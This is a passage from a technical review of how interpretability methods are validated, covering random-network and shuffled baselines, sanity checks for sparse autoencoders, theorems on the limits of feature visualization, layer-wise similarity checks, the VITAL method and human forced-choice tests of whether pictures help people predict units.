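Shuffling the values destroys their smoothness. On the 4,000 grid points used for scoring, the typical correlation for shuffled values is about 1/√4000, or 0.016, so a correlation of 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero. But two smooth fields can correlate far more strongly than that merely because both rise from left to right. The shuffle therefore tests whether the quantity is smooth, which was not in doubt.

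The same mistake is easy to make with pictures. Suppose someone measures how face-like a feature visualization is by its correlation with an average face, then compares that score with the scores of pixel-shuffled copies. The copies look like static, so almost any blurry image with a bright center will score higher. A fair comparison uses visualizations of random units made with the same settings, because those are blurry too.

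Patil and colleagues instead used 5 untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations as the null model. Of 25 quantities, 13 had a feature that beat the 95th percentile of these networks, and a probe on the whole layer beat it for 16. Chance would give only one or two. No feature beat it for the heat equation, even though the network had solved that equation to within 0.1%. The solution is a smooth bump, and networks that had never seen the equation represented it just as well. So a failure to beat the null model can mean that the target is too simple to reveal learning, not that the network learned nothing.

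They then wrote down five predictions, with thresholds, before training networks on three new equations. All five held, with 23 of 24 individual items passing. In one case, a probe accounted for 99% of the variation in an equation's diffusion term, compared with 15% at the 95th percentile of the null networks. As a negative control, they predicted that the plain size of the solution would not beat the null networks by the required margin, since any network represents it. Researchers who test pictures should likewise choose the null model and the structure they are looking for in advance.

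### Random directions

A random direction in activation space mixes a layer's units with random weights, so comparing units with random directions amounts to using the rotated null model. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the real images that most activated random directions. The images for each direction seemed to share a theme as clearly as the images for a single unit did. The researchers judged this by eye, from a handful of top images per direction.

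*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured interpretability by checking how well the regions where a unit was most active overlapped with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". After the activations were rotated, fewer directions matched a concept, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Olah and colleagues, who studied optimized pictures the same year, reported that random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than single units. This fits both findings.

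The measured result is better evidence than the impression from 2013, and it suggests that single units are somewhat special. For pictures, the useful measure is therefore how much more often units look interpretable than random directions do. This comparison can't show whether training was necessary, because random directions in a trained layer still mix learned features.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

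Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single units often respond to several unrelated things. These have faced the most thorough tests against random baselines. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

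- the trained model;
- one with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- one like it that kept the trained word vectors;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, the trained model with fresh noise in place of every word.

For each autoencoder, they picked 100 features at random. A second language model read passages that activated a feature, wrote a description of it, and used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

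Defenders responded quickly in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, where several commenters blamed the scoring. Many features of a random model respond to a single word, and "activates on this word" is the easiest description to write and to check. One commenter noted that all the sampled features shown for the random models were single-word features. Others pointed out that Anthropic had tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023 and found many single-word features, plus others that fired on seemingly arbitrary passages and that its researchers could not interpret.

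Heap and colleagues' data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. In the trained model the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in the random models it tended to stay low. The two kinds of model therefore differ in a way the usual score doesn't detect. They say explicitly that they don't claim autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title emphasizes the metrics.

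The dispute is therefore more about the statistic T than about the autoencoders. Scoring pictures by how easily someone can describe them would have the same weakness, because the stripes that maximize some untrained units are very easy to describe.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Comparing against a language model with random weights tests whether the features depend on what the language model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder, which tests whether the autoencoder has to learn anything. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in activation space. They froze the encoder at random values in one version and the decoder in another. In a third, training could change each decoder direction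 but had to keep its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three random seeds for one common design, with 73,728 features, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing accuracy is how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a text's language or sentiment; guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

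| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automatic descriptions like those Heap and colleagues used, the nearly frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. Their main comparison takes the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline matches trained autoencoders on all of them. In their own significance tests, trained autoencoders were ahead in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality because there were only three seeds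 per version.

The nearly frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. In this 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The decoder can therefore learn a great deal within its limits. The versions with a fully frozen part are fairer null models, and they do much worse on explained variance and editing.

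These objections weaken the probing result least. A frozen decoder reached 0.692 against 0.721, and Korznikov and colleagues plausibly explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. This is the problem of the 512 channels on a larger scale. Autoencoders may instead represent a concept with several features together. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with probes on five features and still found modest gaps, though in the case above the gap grew from 0.029 to 0.052, which slightly supports this possibility.

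They also made a small comparison with images, using autoencoders trained on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and untrained autoencoders of the same design. For both, they displayed photographs that activated a feature at different strengths. Some trained features showed clearer concepts, but in two of the four layers many were ambiguous. The difference from the untrained features was not always sharp, which the trained examples alone could not have shown.

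Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives another reason to doubt the metrics. Its audit of the standard benchmark suite found that two metrics failed several reliability checks and that the others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed. On a metric that barely separates good autoencoders from bad ones, a random baseline will score close to a trained autoencoder, whatever the trained one has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of autoencoders as such.

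### When several explanations pass

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher skipped a correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. One picture for a unit that responds to both cats and cars is an example.
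- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: a probe shows that a layer contains information about sentiment, and the researcher reports that the network uses it.

Ordinary statistical methods address estimation error, and comparisons with null networks reveal many mismatches. The paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem, and no random baseline can solve it.

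Its smallest example is a network that receives X, which is 0 or 1, copies it to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output still equals X, and concludes that the output depends only on A. Another switches off A and concludes that it depends only on B. Both explanations predict the output perfectly, so both would beat a random network, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, which rules out the explanation with only B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A, leaving the one that includes both.

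In this example the researchers knew which intervention to try, but finding it is usually the hard part in a large network. The problem also arises in more realistic settings. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of text and matched their features one to one with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 50 million tokens the reconstruction was almost as good, but for one common design only 29% of the features had a close match. With 5 million tokens that share fell to 2%, though the reconstruction was only modestly worse. So two autoencoders can describe the same activations about equally well with largely different lists of features.

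If a unit's visualization looks like fur, the unit may detect fur, or it may detect any fine, streaky texture. Both explanations predict fur-like pictures from the trained network and none from the null networks, so even p = 0.001 would not favour either. The unit's responses to photographs of smooth-coated dogs, and of streaky things that aren't animals, would distinguish them.

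## Compare the network's response to the picture and to natural images

Photographs can be used to test the picture as well as the unit. A feature visualization is meant to explain how a network handles ordinary images, so a good picture for the class "cat" should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues turned this idea into a check for ordinary networks, separate from their demonstration with the rigged feather unit. The check needs no human raters or second network.

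### The layer-by-layer check

The check is easiest to run on the final layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for a known class.

1. Optimize several pictures for one class, such as "cat".
2. Collect photographs of cats and of other classes, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
3. Feed all of them to the network and record the activations in every layer.
4. In each layer, compute the Spearman rank correlation between the activations for two images. Do this for pairs of cat photographs (s_same), for a cat photograph paired with a photograph from another class (s_diff), and for a cat photograph paired with a cat visualization (s_vis). Average each over many pairs.
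5. Scale the result:

S = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

An S of 1 means the visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and an S of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a layer with only five units.

| Unit | Cat photo A | Cat photo B | Pizza photo | Cat visualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
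| 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The rank correlation with cat photo A is 0.8 for cat photo B, 0.2 for the pizza and 0.3 for the visualization. So S = (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17, and in this layer the visualization is only slightly more cat-like than the pizza. Its activations are also several times larger than those for the other pictures, but this doesn't affect S because rank correlation depends only on the order of the activations. A picture can therefore get a low score for activating the wrong units, but not for activating the right ones too strongly.

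### The result on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest outputs 802,816 numbers. They estimated that comparing every pair of photographs across all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 1,800 years, so they chose ten classes at random and sampled the pairs. They used ten visualizations for each class.

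S stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The rise in similarity in the last layers offers limited reassurance, because the optimizer was raising the class score. The network computes that score from its last layers, so those layers had to respond somewhat as they do to natural images of the class. Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations in late layers may have come about in different ways.

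A reviewer suggested that visualizations might fail only because they are unlike the training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed s_same and s_diff with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most networks, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. If unfamiliar images always scattered the activations, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object should have produced nearly unrelated activations. Their activations were still far more similar than those of a visualization and a photograph of the same class, except in the last few layers.

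This rules out unfamiliar objects as the explanation, but not unfamiliar style, because both collections contain only photographs. Drawings, such as a pencil drawing of a cat, would be a useful further control. If drawings that the network classifies correctly also scored near 0, a low score would be weaker evidence against a visualization.

The layout of the pictures may also lower the score. The correlation compares the 802,816 values in the largest layer (64 channels at 112 × 112 positions) position by position, so a picture with the right features in the wrong places would score lower. Photographs of one class often have the object in the middle, while visualizations tend to repeat a motif across the image. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

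*Feature Accentuation*, by a second group, used the same approach with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and conventional visualizations again did poorly.

### Reading a high or a low score

A picture can pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which cows always appear on grass. Suppose one unit responds only to the grass, and its visualization is a realistic cow in a meadow. The network would process this picture much like its training photographs of cows, so the picture would pass, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Real photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically, yet they have the same ambiguity. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a picture to be trustworthy.

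Whether the network must respond similarly to the picture and to natural images depends on the claim. Suppose fur alone is enough to activate a unit, and the visualization shows only fur. Photographs of dogs also contain legs, eyes and lawns, so they will activate many units that the picture doesn't. The picture would get a low similarity score even though "fur activates this unit" is true. One thing Olah and colleagues wanted from optimization was to isolate causes in this way. But a low score does count against the stronger claim that the picture shows how the network gets from a photograph of a dog to its answer.

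Differences in the earliest layers may be harmless too. These layers respond to edges and colours, and unusual colours need not matter if the later layers respond to the image as they would to a cat. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but point out that the low scores continue into the middle layers. The objection is much weaker for those layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to textures and parts of objects.

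Their conclusion, that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images", is broader than the evidence. They tested one method on ten output units of one network, and they say other networks might give different results. For that method on that network, though, the finding is strong, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who presents a similar picture as an explanation of how a network processes natural images.

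A unit in a middle layer has no class, so the check needs adapting. A researcher can replace the class photographs with photographs that strongly activate the unit, replace the photographs of other classes with random ones, and compare only the layers that feed into the unit.

### What a peak tells about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no version of activation maximization can be guaranteed to avoid the problem, because knowing where a function peaks reveals very little about its other values.

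They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the optimizer works perfectly and finds the images x_max and x_min with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. Φ(f) denotes these four results together. The viewer can then use any rule D to predict f(x) for every other image from Φ(f). The error ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖ is the largest gap between the predicted and actual activations over all images.

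Proposition 1 describes a rule that always works to some extent. There is a D such that, for every f,

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The rule is to predict the halfway value for every image, regardless of what the pictures look like. Its error can never be more than half the range.

Theorem 1 states that no other rule can promise more. For every rule D and every neural network unit f, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same extremes, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

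‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

Two functions can have identical "visualizations" and still respond very differently to other inputs. Suppose g and h each take a number x between 0 and 1. Function g rises slowly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.05 at x = 0.5, then steeply to 1 at x = 1. Function h rises steeply from 0 to 0.95 over the first half, then slowly to 1. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are the same. Any single prediction for the midpoint will therefore be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. This minimum error approaches 0.5 as the two midpoint values move closer to 0 and 1.

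Theorem 2 covers the easier task of deciding whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same pair of functions rules this out too, because f(x) is near the minimum for one (0.05) and near the maximum for the other (0.95).

Knowing more about the function helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive.

| What the viewer knows about f | What the extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, piecewise linear, or always increasing | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
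| It is convex (it never bends downward) | At best, an error of a quarter of the range |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | A useful prediction only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | Nothing better than the halfway guess in some cases, an exact prediction in others |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | An exact prediction |

The picture can fail to predict a unit's response to other images even when the unit is a linear function of just two pixels. For example, one unit could output 0.95a − 0.05b + 0.05 and another 0.05a − 0.95b + 0.95, where a and b are the brightness of the pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both units reach their maximum of 1 when a is white and b is black, and their minimum of 0 when a is black and b is white. But when both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 0.95 and the second 0.05. Maximizing the output pushes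 every pixel to its limit, so the picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

Regularization can fix the problem in this case. If a penalty on the sum of squared pixel values replaces the limits, the best image for a linear unit is proportional to its weights, so it shows exactly what the unit computes. Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception. A regularizer can therefore make a picture more informative as well as better looking, at least for units simple enough for this math to apply.

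### How much the theorems matter for trained networks

The theorems prove that for any unit there could be another with the same picture and different behaviour, but not that training ever produces such a unit. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which networks could easily learn, but they don't say how often this happens. Finding out would take a much better theory of what networks learn from real data.

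The theorems also measure a prediction's error at its worst input. In the example with g and h, suppose someone predicts that the function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Whichever function is true, the prediction is off by 0.45 at the midpoint but by only 0.225 on average over the interval. Always predicting 0.5 is off by about 0.36 on average. So knowing the extremes reduced the average error, even though it hardly improved the worst case. Someone studying a unit usually cares more about its typical response to photographs than about the worst image anyone could construct.

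A viewer often has more than the two extremes, such as several diverse pictures and a set of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the results extend to a handful of top images, since two functions can share their five highest peaks and differ nearby. That is true, but each added measurement rules out some functions, and a few thousand photographs with their activations rule out many.

Other assumptions in the theorems favor feature visualization. In practice, optimizers find a nearby peak rather than the highest one, and researchers seldom make a picture of the minimum.

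People can predict a typical unit's responses from feature visualizations somewhat better than chance, which is consistent with the theorems but not explained by them. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, as their theory suggests. They took 84 units of Inception-V1 for which other researchers had measured how well people understood the visualizations, and started an optimization from photographs that strongly activated each unit. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less over the first steps (a correlation of −0.36). But how far the whole search strayed from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with people's performance (0.02), and they regard the result as preliminary.

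The theorems suggest that most of the confidence in an interpretation of a picture must come from knowing how networks usually behave, or from testing the unit on other images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm. They also recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run the layer-by-layer check on it.

### Super-stimuli

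An optimized image can often activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) calls an optimized image a super stimulus if it produces a higher activation than every image in a large collection. For one output unit of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the best of 1,431,167 ImageNet images reached 40.55, while an image evolved over a few hundred generations reached 72.42, about 1.8 times as high. More recently, Bladon and Bent optimized an image that activates the face area of their brain model about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face does.

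As with Szokalski and Modrzejewski's two images, you can't tell from the activation alone whether a super-stimulus exaggerates something the unit normally responds to. One check is to stop the optimizer when the activation reaches the top of the natural range and see whether the structure is already in the image. If it appears only at twice that level, it isn't evidence about how the unit responds to ordinary inputs.

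In some networks, photographs and visualizations produce more similar activations. Geirhos and colleagues found this in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, where a photograph activated some units slightly more than the visualization did.

Some optimized pictures activate a unit less than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues compared visualizations for 90 inner units of an ordinary ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A picture made with the Fourier basis had only a 31% chance of activating the unit more than one of those photographs did, and a picture made with MACO had a 26% chance. The random crops and other constraints that make the pictures look better probably account for part of this. Such a picture is neither a natural image nor the unit's true maximum, so it helps to print its activation next to the highest activation from a photograph.

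### Photographs from the whole range of activations

Optimization shows one end of a unit's activation range, or both ends if the researcher also minimizes. Olah and colleagues point out in *Feature Visualization* that a dataset lets researchers look at everything in between. Most still look only at the top few images, which, like the optimized picture, show little more than the upper end of the range.

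The middle of the range matters because the network uses it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect on the network. The images that produced lower activations were often very different, and the top images did not reliably predict them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) likewise found that a neuron's lowest and highest activations tend to correspond to different kinds of concept.

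*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested this by masking the activations in one range at a time and counting how many of the network's predictions changed. Masking lower ranges changed about as many predictions as masking the highest. But some of the lower ranges had labels, such as "sky or blue", that most neurons shared, so describing those ranges reveals little about what distinguishes one neuron from another.

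*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) studied a network with a known bias. The bias did not show in the images that activated the network most, but it did show in images from the middle of the activation range. The researchers used these mid-range images to find groups of data that broke the misleading pattern, then retrained the network on those groups. An auditor who looked only at the top images, or only at an optimized picture, could easily have missed the bias.

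However, a concept that fades at lower activations needs careful interpretation. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) automatically describes neurons in words. Its descriptions matched random samples from the top 0.1% of images quite well, but samples from the top 1% and 5% showed only slightly related concepts. Descriptions of colours continued to match better than descriptions of objects. Part of this decline occurs because the collection contains a limited number of images of each concept. If a collection has 1,000 equally common classes, each makes up 0.1% of the images, so even for a perfect detector of one class, at least nine tenths of the top 1% would show something else. Before concluding that a unit responds to several things, a researcher should therefore count how many images in the collection show the concept found in the unit's top images.

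A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Run the unit on a large collection of photographs, and sort them by activation.
2. Divide the sorted list into bands, for example the top 0.1%, the rest of the top 1%, the rest of the top 5%, and several wider bands below.
3. Draw the same number of photographs at random from each band, say 20.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the visualization mark which photographs contain the claimed structure.
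5. Mark where the visualization's own activation falls on the same scale.

Suppose fur appears in 19 of 20 photographs in the top activation band, 12 of 20 in the next, and 3 of 20 in the one below, which matches the rate in the whole collection. These counts would support the claim that fur goes with strong activations of the unit and that something else explains the weaker ones. *Probing the Probes* cites similar advice from 2018 to show images from several quantiles so that extreme ones don't dominate.

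Sampling the whole range doesn't remove every weakness of dataset examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) emphasizes that they are correlational, so the problem of the bird on the branch remains in every band. Editing the photographs helps with this. If painting over the branch lowers the activation and painting over the bird doesn't, the unit responds to the branch. The collection may also be biased, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it may lack the images that would be most informative about a unit. An optimizer can produce an image of the missing kind, which is a good reason to use both methods.

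### VITAL

Görgün and colleagues try to avoid super-stimuli. Their method, VITAL, searches for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs, rather than one that maximizes the unit's activation.

1. Choose reference images. For a class, these are 50 random training photographs of it. For an inner unit, they are the 50 patches of photographs that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
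2. In several layers, list each channel's activations at all positions in a reference image, and sort the list from lowest to highest. Average the sorted lists over the references.
3. Start from a random image, feed it to the network, and sort its activations in the same way.
4. Compare the lowest value with the lowest average value, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The loss is the average squared difference, plus small penalties for noise.
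5. Change the pixels to reduce the loss, and repeat from step 3.

An invented example shows how this affects repeated motifs. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the sorted average over the references is 0, 1, 3, 7, so photographs usually have one strong response. An image with activations 9, 1, 8, 7 has three strong responses. Its targets are 7, 0, 3 and 1, and the loss is (4 + 1 + 25 + 36)/4 = 16.5. Most of the loss comes from the two extra strong responses, so the optimizer weakens those, whereas activation maximization would have strengthened all three.

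For inner units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit under study. Without this step, the picture for a unit that detects beaks might include grass, for example, because photographs of birds often contain it.

VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize than those from earlier methods. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier basis. CLIP, which was not used to make them, recognized 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs.

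Görgün and colleagues don't report running the layer-by-layer check, but VITAL should do well on it because its objective is similar. The check measures whether a picture and photographs of its class produce similar activations in each layer, and VITAL reduces a closely related difference in several layers. VITAL sorts the activations, which discards their positions, while the check keeps them. But if some channels are generally strong for a class and others weak, matching their levels would raise the correlation even if the activations were in the wrong positions. A high score would therefore mainly confirm that the optimization had worked.

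*Feature Accentuation* has this problem more directly, because its penalty keeps the new image's activations close to the original photograph's. At moderate strengths of the penalty, its pictures correlated with photographs of the class more than those photographs correlated with one another, which the researchers call "supernatural". Similarly, an average face resembles most faces more than they resemble each other. But the same method can turn part of a photograph of an iguana into something like a school bus, although the network detects nothing bus-like in the original. The researchers warn that realistic pictures are not automatically good explanations.

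VITAL's standard loss for class pictures uses activations from layers below the class unit and photographs that share the unit's label. It doesn't include the unit's activation or incoming weights, so scrambling those weights wouldn't change the picture. The picture therefore shows what the lower layers respond to in photographs of the class, but not which of those features the class unit uses.

Görgün and colleagues compared two pictures for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The standard picture shows a whole mushroom. When they added relevance scores, which do depend on the class unit, the picture showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people find easy to interpret and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. The second picture is better evidence of what the unit responds to, provided the relevance scores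 are accurate. Those scores need their own checks because they come from a method related to saliency maps.

The reference images also affect the result. In one experiment, Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, and CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. They point out that even the worst of these pictures beat earlier methods. The network was the same throughout, so the change came entirely from the photographs. ResNet-50 itself still assigned more than 99.8% of the pictures to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal that the references were contaminated.

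To get a result that VITAL doesn't guarantee, a researcher can apply the check to layers it didn't match, using photographs that weren't among the references. A control with the wrong references would be even more informative. If VITAL produces a convincing dog when given photographs of dogs as references for a unit that responds to cars, then a convincing picture is no evidence about the unit. Comparing the unit's activation for that dog with its activation for a picture made from the right references would show whether the unit affected what VITAL produced.

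## Test whether the picture helps people predict the unit

Researchers can also test feature visualizations on people. If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should predict the unit's response to new images better than someone who hasn't. This test can catch misleading pictures, such as the cow in a meadow for a unit that responds to grass, even when the network processes them much like photographs.

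### The forced-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version of this test that most later studies adapt. One trial goes as follows.

1. The screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side, and nine that activate it least on the other. The references are either all synthetic or all photographs.
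2. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other hardly at all.
3. The person picks the one that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image networks answered questions about 45 channels of Inception-V1. With no references, they were right close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With synthetic references made by Olah and colleagues' method, they were right 82% of the time. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

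A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of references. People predicted more accurately with photographs than with synthetic images, both when they saw a single strongly activating image (73% against 64%) and when they saw nine of each kind (91% against 72%). The 13 people with no background in the field did about as well as the ten experts. People using synthetic references scored 82% in the first experiment but 72% in the same format in the second, so comparing scores from different experiments is risky.

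Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these pictures are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This is fair, but a person can match one photograph of a dog to another without knowing which part of the dog the unit responds to.

They also tried stopping the optimizer once the synthetic images activated a channel about as strongly as photographs do. The resulting pictures had low contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. But the fully optimized images, which activated the channel about ten times as strongly, helped people predict its responses to photographs. So structure that appears only at activations far above the natural range can still be informative, and stopping the optimizer early is too strict to be the only check.

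### Covering part of the image

Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes a unit to activate from what only accompanies those causes. If so, synthetic images should be especially useful for predicting how a change to an image affects the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering part of it. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. People had to say which copy activated the unit more.

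Each of five groups of 50 online workers saw a different kind of reference image.

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| Both kinds mixed | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% |
| None | 60% |

The group without references beat 50% because common sense helps. Always choosing the copy whose main object is least covered is correct 63% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure the synthetic images added 7 points, although accuracy with them was 17 points above 50%.

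These results don't support the idea that synthetic images are better at showing causes. But the task may be poor at detecting such an advantage, because the blurred photographs directly marked the most important patch and still helped no more than the others.

Fel and colleagues later used a similar covering task to test MACO. They compared its pictures with Fourier-basis pictures and with no pictures, but not with photographs, the simplest alternative. Their experiment therefore can't show whether MACO's pictures help people predict the unit better than photographs do.

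### Newer networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reused the original task to compare nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. About 30 people judged each of 767 units. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, and they scored no higher on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every network tested with both, including the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, although its synthetic images helped more than the ordinary ResNet-50's.

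All these scores come from the easiest questions, in which the two queries are from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also drew queries from around the 99th percentile of activations, which is still very high. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and fell close to 50% with synthetic images. So people who can predict a unit's response to its most extreme images may know little about its response to slightly less extreme ones.

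### Replacing people with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units on people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program take the test instead. It uses DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, q⁺ and q⁻ the corresponding queries, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The program's probability of answering correctly is

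p = σ(α[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α sets how confident the program is. Suppose the four similarities, in the order of the formula, are 0.50, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, and α is 6. The bracket equals 0.3, and p is σ(1.8), or about 0.86. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such questions.

With photographs as references, the scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, then tested 236 people on them. People did much better on the units the program had rated easy. For synthetic references, the researchers report a close match with human scores only for averages over whole networks, so the evidence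 for using the program to judge a single picture is weaker.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, again with photographs as references. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. For a ResNet-50, the average score was above chance before training, apparently because many untrained units respond to colour. It peaked after the first pass through the training images and then declined as the network became more accurate. So a high score can mean that a unit responds to something simple, much as single-word features raised the scores of random language models.

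Other researchers are automating similar tests. *AutoPsych* uses similarity models such as DreamSim in an odd-one-out task for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. However, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes how shortcuts in public evaluation data for automated interpretability could inflate scores.

### Right answers by elimination

Several participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said they had relied on the weakly activating references. If one query clearly resembles those references, a participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit detects.

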